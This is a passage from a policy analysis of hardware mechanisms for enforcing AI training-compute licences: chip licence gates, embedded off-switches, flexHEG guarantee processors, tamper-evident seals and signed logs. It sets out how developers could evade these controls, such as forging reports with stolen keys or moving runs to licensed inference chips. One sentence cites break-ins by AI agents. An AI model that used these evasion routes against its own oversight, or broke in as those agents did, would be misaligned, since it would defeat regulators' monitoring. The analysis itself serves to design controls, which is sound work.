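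A licence can depend on the content of a run as well as its size. Shavit gives the example of a rule that limits a model's performance if its developer used more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning to teach it to write code. To enforce this, the regulator would need the run's settings and the finished model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and the origin of training data among the properties that inspectors can verify now or soon. That seems optimistic for data, given the problems with proof-of-learning.

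The precision inspectors need also varies with the rule. Leaving a few hundred documents out of a transcript would barely change the compute total. For a rule about models trained mainly on biological sequences, a random sample of 400 documents would usually be enough to estimate the sequences' share to within five percentage points. But as Donaghy and colleagues warn, a few examples can be enough to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some chosen input triggers), and approximate checks could miss those examples. If a licence prohibited specific training material, the regulator might need a record of every batch and a replay exact enough to show that nothing else went in.

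## Licence gates on chips compared with logs read afterwards

Counters and weight snapshots leave evidence for a regulator to read later, when the training run may already be over. A licence gate acts sooner, because the chip stops or slows down unless it holds a valid authorisation. This seems to suit a licensing law, although the published designs license chips rather than the training runs that the law would cover. A faulty gate can also idle the data centre of a company that has done nothing illegal.

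### Offline licensing

Kulp and colleagues proposed a gate called offline licensing in a 2024 RAND report. The licence is a small signed file that the owner can load by hand, so the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. According to Ansari, the chip falls to 1% of its computing performance when the licence runs out.

O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into three parts. The licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter tracks that work, and a throttle limits the chip once it has used its allowance. The meter could track operations, energy, running time or data moved to memory. The throttle could shut the chip down, slow all of it, or slow only a single function.

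A floor of 1% could still let a very large fleet complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A million throttled H100s would match 10,000 running at full speed. If they could still exchange data quickly enough, they would complete the run in 290 days at 40% utilisation. A million throttled Rubin chips training in FP8 would need less than 17 days. The floor would have to be much lower for fleets of that size.

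Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the RAND idea into a design that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. The regulator signs a licence containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. The chip then works through four steps:

1. At power-up, after secure boot, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
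2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to its meter. Otherwise it does no computing until the owner supplies a valid licence.
4. It subtracts clock cycles from the meter as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for the next licence.

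Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 would use in a little over six days. Cycles are easy to count, and Petrie wanted only to enable or disable chips, not to control what they do. But cycles are a crude measure of training compute. With the same number of cycles, the chip might do 2.2 × 10^20 operations in BF16 at 40% utilisation, or five times as many in FP8 at full speed.

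In this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so owners need spare licences. But a developer with many spares could keep working long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before sending new ones. The safest place to record used licences is a set of one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them free. If a chip had 100 free fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

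Petrie estimates that a firmware-only prototype would take about three months and a sturdier version six. It would still be open to physical attacks, for example on the wires that carry the meter's signal.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

In the firmware design, an attacker can unlock the chip by defeating one licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits. Each "security block" controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

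Each block on the chip has an allowance of zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it to the licensing office, probably through the chip's owner. The office signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance, and subtracts one each time it performs its function. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip can no longer compute correctly. The office never has to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

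The circuits are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors, and one published random-number generator needs only 70. Ten thousand blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The circuits also hold no secrets an attacker could extract, because the factory hardwires only the office's public number into them.

Issuing the licences could be harder than building the blocks. Each block needs its own licence, so daily renewal for 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take a billion signatures a day, or about 11,600 a second. Computers can do this, but the signing key would have to be in constant use, which makes it harder to guard than a key that officials take out of a safe once a month. Each chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and Petrie expects operators of isolated data centres to worry that someone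 could smuggle data out that way.

So many blocks make a chip harder to unlock but give it more ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect, about 1% of chips would contain at least one bad block. Factory tests should catch most of these, as they do with other circuits, but a design flaw could lock every chip of that type. Chip designers would also have to agree to include the blocks, and the new chips would take years to replace old ones. Ansari classifies embedded off-switches as still needing research and development.

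Petrie designed the blocks to withstand a covert billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips and, more ambitiously, a hostile state. A lawful developer is much easier to guard against, so if a domestic regulator wanted a gate at all, the firmware version would probably be enough, provided that inspectors sometimes checked the chips for tampering.

### Intel On Demand and Nvidia's mining limiter

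Chip makers have already sold chips that restrict their owners. Intel built extra circuits for particular tasks, such as its Data Streaming Accelerator, into two generations of its Xeon server processors and charged customers to switch them on. Customers did so by loading a key certificate and an activation licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Spills Some Beans on Software-Defined Xeon CPUs*. They could pay once for permanent access or pay by use.

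Intel On Demand also had a log. Intel's (2022) documentation describes a "meter certificate" with a counter for each feature, normally in seconds, and a master counter of powered-on time that only goes up. The processor could sign a fingerprint of this record for others to verify. Intel therefore combined a gate, a meter and attestation on one commercial processor, although the meter measured time rather than arithmetic.

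Intel's pay-to-unlock scheme seems to be over. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that it is absent from Xeon 6, the next generation. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* infers that Intel has abandoned the idea, and says the main complaint was that customers were paying twice for circuits they already owned. In April 2026, Ansari still repeated RAND's comparison of offline licensing with a "commercially viable" Intel product. Intel showed that the engineering works, but customers disliked the scheme, and AI developers would probably dislike a government-controlled lock even more.

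Nvidia built a limiter into some graphics cards for a different purpose, to slow cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it released a gaming card that detected when its owner was mining Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards, but miners had defeated it by mid-2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon afterwards.

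Nvidia's limiter is a discouraging precedent for any gate that has to recognise what a chip is doing. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build because it doesn't have to distinguish between types of work. The limiter is also a somewhat unfair comparison for AI gates, because Nvidia had sold the cards to huge numbers of people who profited immediately from beating it and had little to fear if Nvidia found out. A frontier developer would have to beat a gate on thousands of chips in view of its own staff, and a regulator could fine it.

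### A licensed chip can do an unlicensed run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and uses most of them to answer customers' queries. The regulator does not object, so it licenses all the chips. The developer then moves 32,000 of them to an unlicensed training run of 10^26 FLOP. Neither gate described above would interfere with the run, because every chip has a valid licence.

Capping the compute in each licence is of limited help, because ordinary work counts towards the cap too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed budget of FLOP, so that a developer can complete a large run only if the regulator renews the budgets. If 100,000 chips had 10^21 FLOP each, they could do 10^26 in total. But at 40% utilisation, ordinary work would use this up in 29 days, and the regulator would have to renew the budgets to keep the developer's service running.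 The regulator would still have to determine how much of the work was training, as with operation counters.

To license a run, the regulator needs the chips to apply the authorisation to one job. The licence could include a fingerprint of the program, the settings and the random starting weights. The encrypted connections that O'Gara and colleagues suggest could then keep other chips out of the job.

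The chips would also have to share one compute total. For a licensed run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 64,000 H100s, the simplest method is to give each chip an allowance of 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, enough for about 90 days. If 2% of the chips failed halfway through, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP would go unused. The developer would need new allowances for the replacement chips, and the office would have to cancel the old ones or accept a possible overrun of 1%.

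Even then, the developer could copy the partly trained model to its inference chips and continue training there, so those chips would need a narrower licence too. Petrie suggests, as future work, licences that permit computation only with particular weights. A chip with such a licence could serve a finished model but not train it, because the first update would change the weights. Engineers also need chips for experiments, and a developer could combine 100 experimental licences of 10^24 FLOP into a full run unless the office could see that each job started where the last one stopped.

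*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions and requiring a licence only for high-risk ones. This suits a training law better than requiring a licence for all use, but the chip must be able to distinguish the two kinds of action. Nobody has built a gate for individual runs. Ansari found no prototype of a related scheme, in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, and rates it speculative. The open questions he lists include who would hold the keys and what would happen if one party didn't respond.

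Since cloud providers can check licences for rented chips, a gate inside the chip would matter mainly for developers with their own data centres.

### Wrongful shutdowns

If a mistake at the licensing office locks a developer out of 100,000 chips for a day, and each chip is worth $2 an hour, the cost is:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million

That covers only idle chips. A developer with $22 billion in annual sales takes in about $60 million a day, and it would also lose some of that revenue and its customers' trust.

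Even rare faults in the gate would also disrupt a large synchronised run, where all the chips may have to wait for one that has locked. If a fault locked each chip once every ten years on average, nearly nine chips would lock each day in a run on 32,000. Training software already copes with broken chips by going back to the last saved copy of the model, but the gate would add more interruptions.

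A milder throttle would reduce the damage when a licence expired by mistake. The chips could slow only the connections between racks, much as the "fixed set" design does permanently, so customers would still get answers while officials corrected the error.

A faulty log does much less harm because the chips keep working. The regulator might receive a wrong total or an unreadable signature and would then ask the developer for an explanation.

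### An outage at the licensing office

A gate relies on someone being available to renew the licences. Petrie recommends making them valid for several days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, and planning to send licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices if necessary. The longer validity would not help a data centre that lost power while disconnected, because the allowances in the off-switches return to zero at every restart. The firmware version can use licences it has stored.

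Longer licences also give a developer more time to train without permission. The table shows how much of a 10^26 FLOP run different clusters could complete at 40% utilisation before their licences ran out.

| Cluster | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Done in one day | Done in three days | Done in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s, BF16 | 90 days | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 100,000 H100s, BF16 | 29 days | 3% | 10% | 24% |
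| 40,000 Rubin chips, BF16 | 18 days | 6% | 17% | 39% |
| 40,000 Rubin chips, FP8 | 4 days | 24% | 73% | All of it |

In 2024, a one-week licence would have been a reasonable compromise. On the Rubin cluster, a developer could finish the whole run in FP8 before the chips stopped, even if the regulator had decided not to renew its licence. A log read daily could reveal the run when it was about a quarter complete, if the log showed that the job had no licence. The regulator would then have three days to get the developer to stop. So a licence gate with enough slack to keep chips running through an outage may take effect later than a regulator reading daily logs could intervene.

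Shorter licences would let the gate act faster, but any outage at the licensing office that outlasted them would disable AI data centres across the country. An attacker could cause this deliberately by keeping the office offline. With a log, chips could store their entries during an outage and send them afterwards.

### Stolen and lost keys

Anyone who steals the office's signing key can issue unlimited licences that the gate will accept. In the off-switch design, the office cannot replace the matching public number on chips it has already approved, because the factory built that number into the circuits. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, keeping keys in dedicated security hardware, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. In the firmware version, the maker could update the firmware to replace the public number.

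Losing the key could be worse than having it stolen. If someone destroyed every copy, the office could never issue another licence, and all the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. But each extra copy gives a thief another target, and adding signatories makes it more likely that one will be unavailable during an outage.

A compliance-minded developer is unlikely to steal a government's licensing key, so a domestic regulator should worry more about criminals, foreign states and its own mistakes. With a log, the regulator holds nothing as valuable, because the secret keys stay in the chips, and a thief who extracted one could forge only that chip's reports. Both systems still depend on the chipmaker's firmware key, since a thief with that key could sign firmware that ignored the gate or falsified the log.

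### Who has to go to court

With a log, the regulator must persuade a court before the developer pays a fine, whereas with a gate, the developer loses the use of its chips first and must go to court to regain it. A two-week wait for a hearing would cost the developer $67 million in idle chips, so it might accept a doubtful licence condition to avoid the wait. If officials failed to answer an application, the effect would be the same as a refusal, but they would not have to give a reason.

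Legislators could require written reasons and a hearing within 48 hours, and keep the old licence valid until the judge ruled. They would need an exception for urgent danger, because a run on the fastest clusters could finish before an appeal was decided. A government could still threaten a company it disliked. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much power to restrict the use of chips could hinder legitimate business and infringe on personal freedoms. To guard against this, the law could require a judge or a second agency to co-sign any refusal.

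Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from chip makers, which might approve too many licences to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Chip makers could still distribute the licences from their own servers, which would save the regulator some work but add another system that could fail.

### The equipment each one needs

A gate and a log both need a root of trust, protected firmware and a reliable meter, which are their most expensive parts. The gate also needs a throttle that the owner cannot bypass and an office that can sign licences at any hour. Its meter has to be right the first time, whereas an auditor can correct a wrong total in a log. The log needs storage and people to read it, and governments may be tempted to spend too little on these, while a gate keeps working even if nobody looks at the data.

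Either licence gates or logs would cover only part of a fleet at first. A developer could leave old chips out of a firmware update unless the law made the update compulsory. Petrie proposes checking that chips have been updated by getting a signed report from each one confirming that it can no longer run earlier versions.

### When a gate is worth the trouble

Fines work badly when harm is quick and irreversible. If a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model, a court can order the developer to delete its own copy but can't recover the stolen one. Harm can also occur before release, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed. A small developer may not have enough money to pay for the harm it caused, so even the certainty of a fine would not fully deter it. In these cases, stopping the run is better than punishing the developer afterwards.

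The cost of idle chips is a weak argument against a gate if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose wrongful lockouts idle a developer's chips for two days a year, losing it about $120 million in sales. If the possible harm is $10 billion, the gate would pay for itself by reducing the chance of that harm by 1.2 percentage points a year. For a harm of $100 billion, 0.12 points would be enough. Nobody can estimate these chances with much confidence, but a legislator who thought the danger serious could reasonably accept the lockouts.

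That argument works only for a gate that would stop the dangerous run. A gate on whole chips is more like an emergency stop for all runs. If testers found that a common training method produced dangerous models, the regulator could stop renewing licences and halt everyone, including developers who had not used the method. But a domestic regulator has other ways to do this. Only a few companies operate clusters of this size, at known addresses, and a court can order them to stop or order the utility to cut the power. The gate would stop runs hours or days sooner, which might matter with chips that can finish a run in four days. It would matter more for stolen chips, because their holders ignore court orders.

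Logs are the better choice when the main risk is that a solvent company will cheat for profit. In the earlier example, with a $1.8 billion penalty, hardware had to catch only about one violation in 40 to deter cheating. A log can do that without the power to stop a training run, and its mistakes are easy to correct. Most breaches of a reporting law are of this kind, as are probably most breaches of a licensing law in which a developer starts early or trains past its authorised total, so a gate seems hard to justify for them.

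### Recording the licence without blocking the run

The regulator could also use a log to check licences. At the start of each large job, the developer's software would give every participating chip the licence number. The chip would record it along with the time, its operation count and a fingerprint of the starting weights, then sign the entry and begin work. If the developer gave no number, the chip would record a blank and begin anyway.

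The office could make each licence number long and random, so that nobody could guess it in advance. An entry with the right number would then prove that the office had issued the licence before the chip signed the entry. The regulator's daily challenge would prevent the developer from reusing an old entry. Officials would compare the entries with their own files, so the chip would not have to verify the licence, and an outage at the office would not stop anyone from working.

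The entries would also help tie the compute total to the run. Suppose the licence allows 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the chips have together logged 2.6 × 10^26 under its number. The developer has either exceeded its authorisation or used one licence number for two jobs, and has to explain which. If the fingerprint shows that the run started from partly trained weights, the regulator can ask where the earlier training took place.

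A developer could still record an unlicensed run as inference, and the regulator would again need weight snapshots, customer records or an employee's tip to expose the false label. But the label would now be a signed statement dating from the first day of the run, so managers would find it much harder to claim later that they had misunderstood the counting rules. That would be very useful to a prosecutor who had to prove a wilful breach.

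Most of the parts exist in some form. Intel's processors combined licences with signed usage records, and Petrie suggests that security blocks could produce an audit log of the computations they allow. The main remaining tasks are to build a protected operation counter and agree on a format for log entries. The law would also have to make a blank or false entry an offence in itself.

Legislators may want the option of adding a gate later. Petrie proposes that firmware and hardware gates use the same licence format. A log could use it too, so that a later law could replace logging with a gate without creating a new application process. However, developers might object to a dormant throttle in their chips, and someone who stole the maker's firmware key might be able to activate it. A regulator that wanted only a log could avoid both problems by requiring chips without a throttle, but it would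 have to wait for a new generation of chips if it later wanted a gate.

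## Sealed processors beside each chip: the flexHEG design and a simpler tamper-evident version

A regulator that relies on logs has to trust hardware in the developer's building. If someone can open the server and change the counter or copy the key, the signed record is worthless. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the most ambitious proposal for preventing this, adds a second processor to each AI chip and seals the two in a protected enclosure.

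The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out the idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. The designers mostly had treaties in mind, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. A domestic regulator therefore has to decide how much of the design it needs.

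### What the second processor does

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls the second processor a guarantee processor. It works as follows:

1. Instructions and data travelling to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor compares what it sees with a set of rules, such as a limit on a model's training compute.
3. It signs a statement of the result, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.
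4. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key.

The owner or a regulator could also set the processor to block work that breaks the rules or lacks a licence, but this is optional.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a processor in this position an interlock. With an interlock, the regulator has less need to trust the AI chip. A guarantee processor with roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power could repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 groups of cores and compare the results.

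The interlock can also be used to count the compute behind a model without double counting. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds, with an operation count for each. It attaches this list to any data it sends out. When it receives data, it adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for chips already listed. Suppose chip A performs 60 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 40 and sends its result back. Chip A's list now shows 60 for A and 40 for B, a total of 100. If each chip kept only a running total, A would have added B's 100 to its own 60 and reached 160.

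For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. A record of every calculation would be much harder to store. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by a gigabyte per second in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

These lists would help detect training that a developer has labelled as inference, which a plain operation counter cannot do. Chips running inference typically work in fairly small groups, so their lists should stay short. In a training run on 32,000 chips, every list would soon include all 32,000.

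Data from outside the cluster is a weak point because a developer could save a half-trained model, restart the chips to reset their counts, and load the model again as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processors record a fingerprint of all incoming data so that an auditor can check where it came from. The count can also miss work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data. The EU's guidelines include discarded samples from successful experiments, so a flexHEG total could be too low for a European filing.

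For existing data centres, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server to the wider network, because operators can already swap that card for another manufacturer's. The processor would then not be on the fast connections between chips inside a rack. This hardly matters for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a single rack of 72 Rubin chips would take more than six years to reach it in FP8 at 40% utilisation. The same rack would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 230 days.

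### Cost, speed and readiness

Petrie and Aarne set a target for the added cost but don't estimate what it would actually be. They roughly guess that an increase of 1% to 2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. For a $5 billion data centre, 5% is $250 million, which is a lot to spend on checking compliance with a reporting duty.

Encryption would use some of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes per second with other chips over NVLink and perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so:

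(9 × 10^11 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) = 3.4%

They put the figure at about 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the server and 11% for all traffic to the chip's memory. Dedicated circuits might reduce both figures. But encryption is only part of the work, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

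Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. In April 2025, they thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. If chip makers had to build the parts into new designs, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier training. The tamper-evident enclosure is one of the smaller tasks, at two to ten person-years of work, and could be ready within one to three years.

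The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but this is still far from a sealed processor that inspects all of a chip's data. In April 2026, Ansari rated flexHEG as still needing research and development. Work on the enclosure has continued, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites Happel's proposal from the same year for tamper-proof enclosures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some variant is feasible but expects early versions to compromise on security. A regulator drafting rules in late 2026 should not count on the full system being available soon.

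### From numbered seals to chips that destroy themselves

The enclosure could range from a sticker to a box that ruins the chip inside if someone tampers with it. The table lists the main options from cheapest to most expensive, with the evidence of tampering each would leave.

| Protection | What an inspector would see after interference | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | A broken or missing seal, or a number that does not match the register | A skilled person may be able to open or copy it |
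| Enclosure with a unique surface pattern | Cracks, or a pattern that differs from the original photograph | Every repair requires a new reference photograph |
| Sensing mesh | A recorded alarm, or a gap in the record if the power failed | Needs a battery and can raise false alarms |
| Erasure of secrets | A chip that can no longer sign reports | An ordinary fault can look the same from a distance |
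| Fuses that disable the chip | A chip that no longer works | A false alarm destroys expensive hardware |

Nuclear inspectors use numbered seals. For servers, a technician closes each one with a seal, records the number, and replaces the seal after each repair. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people have found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips without being discovered. Most data centres already have cameras. If each seal took two minutes to check, one inspector could check all 12,500 eight-chip servers in a fleet of 100,000 H100s in about ten weeks.

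A unique surface is harder to copy than a number. For example, the manufacturer could mix reflective flecks into the coating, and inspectors could compare their random arrangement with a photograph taken at installation. A more advanced version embeds a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. No two meshes have the same electrical properties, so the device can measure its own mesh and calculate a secret key from the result, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. If someone drills through the wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key. This works without a battery, but the calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip.

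A sensing mesh monitors the wall continuously and can respond within milliseconds. Other sensors can watch for changes in temperature, voltage or radiation. Such an enclosure is difficult to fit around an AI chip, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat, because air or cooling liquid has to pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices held the highest American rating for physical protection in April 2025, and all were security processors, not AI chips.

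An alarm can erase the signing key. The chip might still be able to train a model, but it could no longer send the regulator a valid report. The lack of a valid report gives the regulator evidence of possible tampering without a visit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every chip also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate if the signal stops.

The most drastic response is to disable the chip permanently. Designers could spread thousands or millions of one-way fuses through its circuits, or store enough charge beside it to burn out essential parts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had one false alarm every 50 years on average, a cluster of 32,000 chips would have 640 a year. Each would require a visit and a new key if the response were erasure, while fuses would cost the developer about $19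 million of hardware a year, assuming $30,000 per chip.

### Why evidence may be enough for a lawful company

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, and recommend self-disabling chips only for guarantees about future use. A reporting law covers past work, so the regulator doesn't need to prevent anyone from opening a server, as long as it can find out afterwards and impose a penalty large enough to deter tampering.

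Tampering with enough chips to hide a frontier training run takes a lot of labour. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s occupies 4,000 servers. If two technicians needed two hours to open each server, alter it and close it convincingly, the job would take 16,000 person-hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The developer would need a sizeable team, but Petrie and Aarne expect a company worried about whistleblowers to trust only a few people with the secret. They note, however, that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, so a larger conspiracy is possible.

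Newer hardware weakens this argument. The same run in FP8 needs only about 1,800 Rubin chips. At four chips per tray, as in NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, that is 450 trays and 1,800 person-hours of work, which three trusted technicians could finish in 15 weeks. The regulator would then have to rely more on finding the damaged parts. In a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, 4.5% of the trays would have been tampered with. An inspector who checked 50 trays at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these, provided the signs of tampering were visible.

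Physical evidence is also useful in court. A developer that understates its compute can blame an ambiguous counting rule, but it would struggle to explain why 450 trays have counterfeit seals and altered counters, all in the cluster where an undeclared run took place. Evidence of tampering could prove that a failure to report was deliberate, and expose the staff who tampered to prosecution. That risk would probably persuade a cautious company to file the report.

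A single broken seal is weak evidence of tampering, however, because technicians open servers for ordinary repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per chip, a 90-day run on 32,000 chips would have about 1,550 interruptions. Many would need only a restart, but the developer would still have many legitimate reasons to open servers and could use them to hide tampering.

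The law could deal with this by requiring the developer to report every broken seal within a day, with photographs, the reason for the repair and the names of two people who were present. Failing to report a broken seal would then be an offence in itself. The developer should also have to hand over failed chips. Petrie and Aarne expect cheats to report a few tampered devices as "lost" or otherwise unavailable for inspection, so the regulator should treat a missing chip as a possible violation and investigate clusters that are missing many.

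### When someone copies a signing key

Using a stolen signing key may leave no marks on the hardware, although the case for tamper evidence assumes that cheating will leave some. If a developer's engineers extract the key from a chip and copy it to an ordinary computer, that computer can sign any total the developer chooses. It can also answer the regulator's daily challenge, because it receives the random number before it signs. Meanwhile, the real chip can work at full speed on an undeclared training run. The engineers have to extract the key only once, perhaps before the regulator has attached a seal. They can then send false reports for years, and every later inspection might find the seal intact.

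This is more serious than a broken counter, because the regulator would have false evidence of compliance. Officials might even decide not to investigate a tip from an employee because the signature was valid.

In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to servers could extract secret keys that confidential computing relies on. Ansari writes that makers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of these products, and Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's version did not claim to withstand them. That limit is reasonable for cloud customers but not for a regulator, because a company suspected of breaking the rules has physical access to the servers in its own building.

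The damage from one stolen key depends on the design. If the regulator accepts a report from any genuine chip without checking which one sent it, the developer could use one key to fake reports for its whole fleet. If each chip has its own key and the regulator expects a daily report from every chip in its register, the developer can use a stolen key to falsify only that chip's total. Hiding work on 32,000 chips would then take 32,000 keys, which would again require large-scale tampering. But if a software flaw revealed the keys, the developer could collect them all without opening any servers. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to look for such flaws because they can plausibly deny having exploited them.

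A single stolen key could be enough to falsify FlexHEG's record of a model's training compute, because each guarantee processor relies on the signed lists it receives from others. A developer with the key could take a model that had already used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, sign a false list showing almost none, and continue training. The model's recorded total would then be far too low, even though the counters on the other chips would still be correct.

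### Replacing keys, comparing records and visiting the chips

Replacing keys regularly would limit how long a stolen key was useful, but doing this remotely may not work. If a chip signs its request for a new key with the old one, anyone who has the old key can register a key of their own. An inspector would instead have to connect equipment directly to each chip to register its new key. At ten minutes per eight-chip server, this would take about 2,100 hours for 100,000 H100s, or roughly a year's work for one inspector. Even with annual replacement, a thief could use a key for up to a year, long enough to complete several large runs. Key replacement is therefore useful for recovering from a known theft but gives weak protection against undetected ones.

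A stolen key doesn't alter other records, so they can still reveal false reports. The regulator would notice if 32,000 H100s reported that they were idle while the site drew 32 megawatts to run them, but it might not notice 1,800 Rubin chips falsely reported as idle at a 100-megawatt site. For a cluster that small, network records from devices outside the AI chips, such as those proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, would be more helpful. To detect a false list in the flexHEG system, the regulator could compare the total for all declared models with the total from all the chips. The 9 × 10^25 FLOP missing from the model's history would still appear in the chips' counts, and the developer would have to explain what the chips had been doing.

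Random inspection is the strongest of these remedies, because copying a key does not change the counter inside the chip. An inspector could read a chip's counter and compare it with the reports sent in the chip's name. If the reports added up to 10^20 FLOP and the counter showed 3 × 10^21, the inspector would have proof of forgery even if the seal were intact. To avoid detection, the developer would have to alter the counter on every chip it used, as well as steal the key. The inspector would need to connect trusted equipment directly to the chip, bypassing the developer's software, because a computer with the stolen key could otherwise answer in the chip's place. Shavit's calculation suggests that a regulator would need to inspect only a small sample of chips when a run uses a large share of the fleet.

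Together, these measures make key theft manageable for most domestic purposes, but they are not enough to handle a flaw that exposes both the keys and the counters on every chip of one type. O'Gara and colleagues point out that makers can fix known flaws in the next generation of chips, and that varied designs would limit how many chips one flaw affected. Until replacement chips arrived, the regulator would have to rely on power records, network records and employees.

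### A simpler version for one country

The 2024 memo was much stricter, calling for a system that nobody could bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It argued that penalties might be useless after an AI catastrophe. The system was also meant to make chip registers and human inspections unnecessary. A domestic regulator enforcing a reporting law can rely on registers, inspections and penalties instead, so the hardware can be simpler.

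| FlexHEG feature | Needed for a domestic reporting law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each registered chip | Yes | Limits what one stolen key can falsify |
| A protected counter that the signing processor reads directly | Yes | Prevents the developer's software from changing the total |
| Signed firmware that cannot return to an older version | Yes | Keeps known flaws closed |
| A record of which chips exchanged data | Yes, for large fleets | Helps expose training labelled as inference |
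| Tamper-evident enclosure | Yes, but seals and cameras may be enough | Inspectors can enter the site |
| Automatic checks that keep the workload secret | No | Auditors can read the developer's files under a duty of confidentiality |
| Self-destruction | No | Courts can punish tampering afterwards |
| A block on chips that miss an update | No | The regulator can fine the developer |
| Approval of new rules by several governments | No | One legislature sets the rules |
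| Processors from several makers that check one another | No | Mainly a defence against hidden backdoors |

Parts of this simpler version could work for a whole building. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending existing attestation to an entire data centre and combining it with verifiable access control and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that operators could in principle add to existing hardware with off-the-shelf parts. Guards and inspectors would ensure that the devices were installed and wired correctly, but would not have to examine the inside of any chip. Petrie and Aarne similarly think that software backed by the security features in current processors may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle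 to hide a major effort to defeat it.

Developers that design their own chips are a partial exception, because they sign their own firmware and a seal would not make it more trustworthy. A guarantee processor from an independent maker would be more valuable in their case, because it could observe the data entering and leaving the developer's chip without needing to see inside it. The regulator could require one only in the network cards of these developers' largest clusters.

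Erasing the signing key when the enclosure is opened is worth adding where inspectors cannot visit, as when the European Commission supervises a developer whose chips are in the United States. Officials in Brussels would not learn of a broken seal in Texas unless someone reported it. If the key were erased, they would at least see that the chip had stopped signing and could demand an explanation.

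## Truck tachographs and diesel engines: regulated devices kept by firms that gain from cheating

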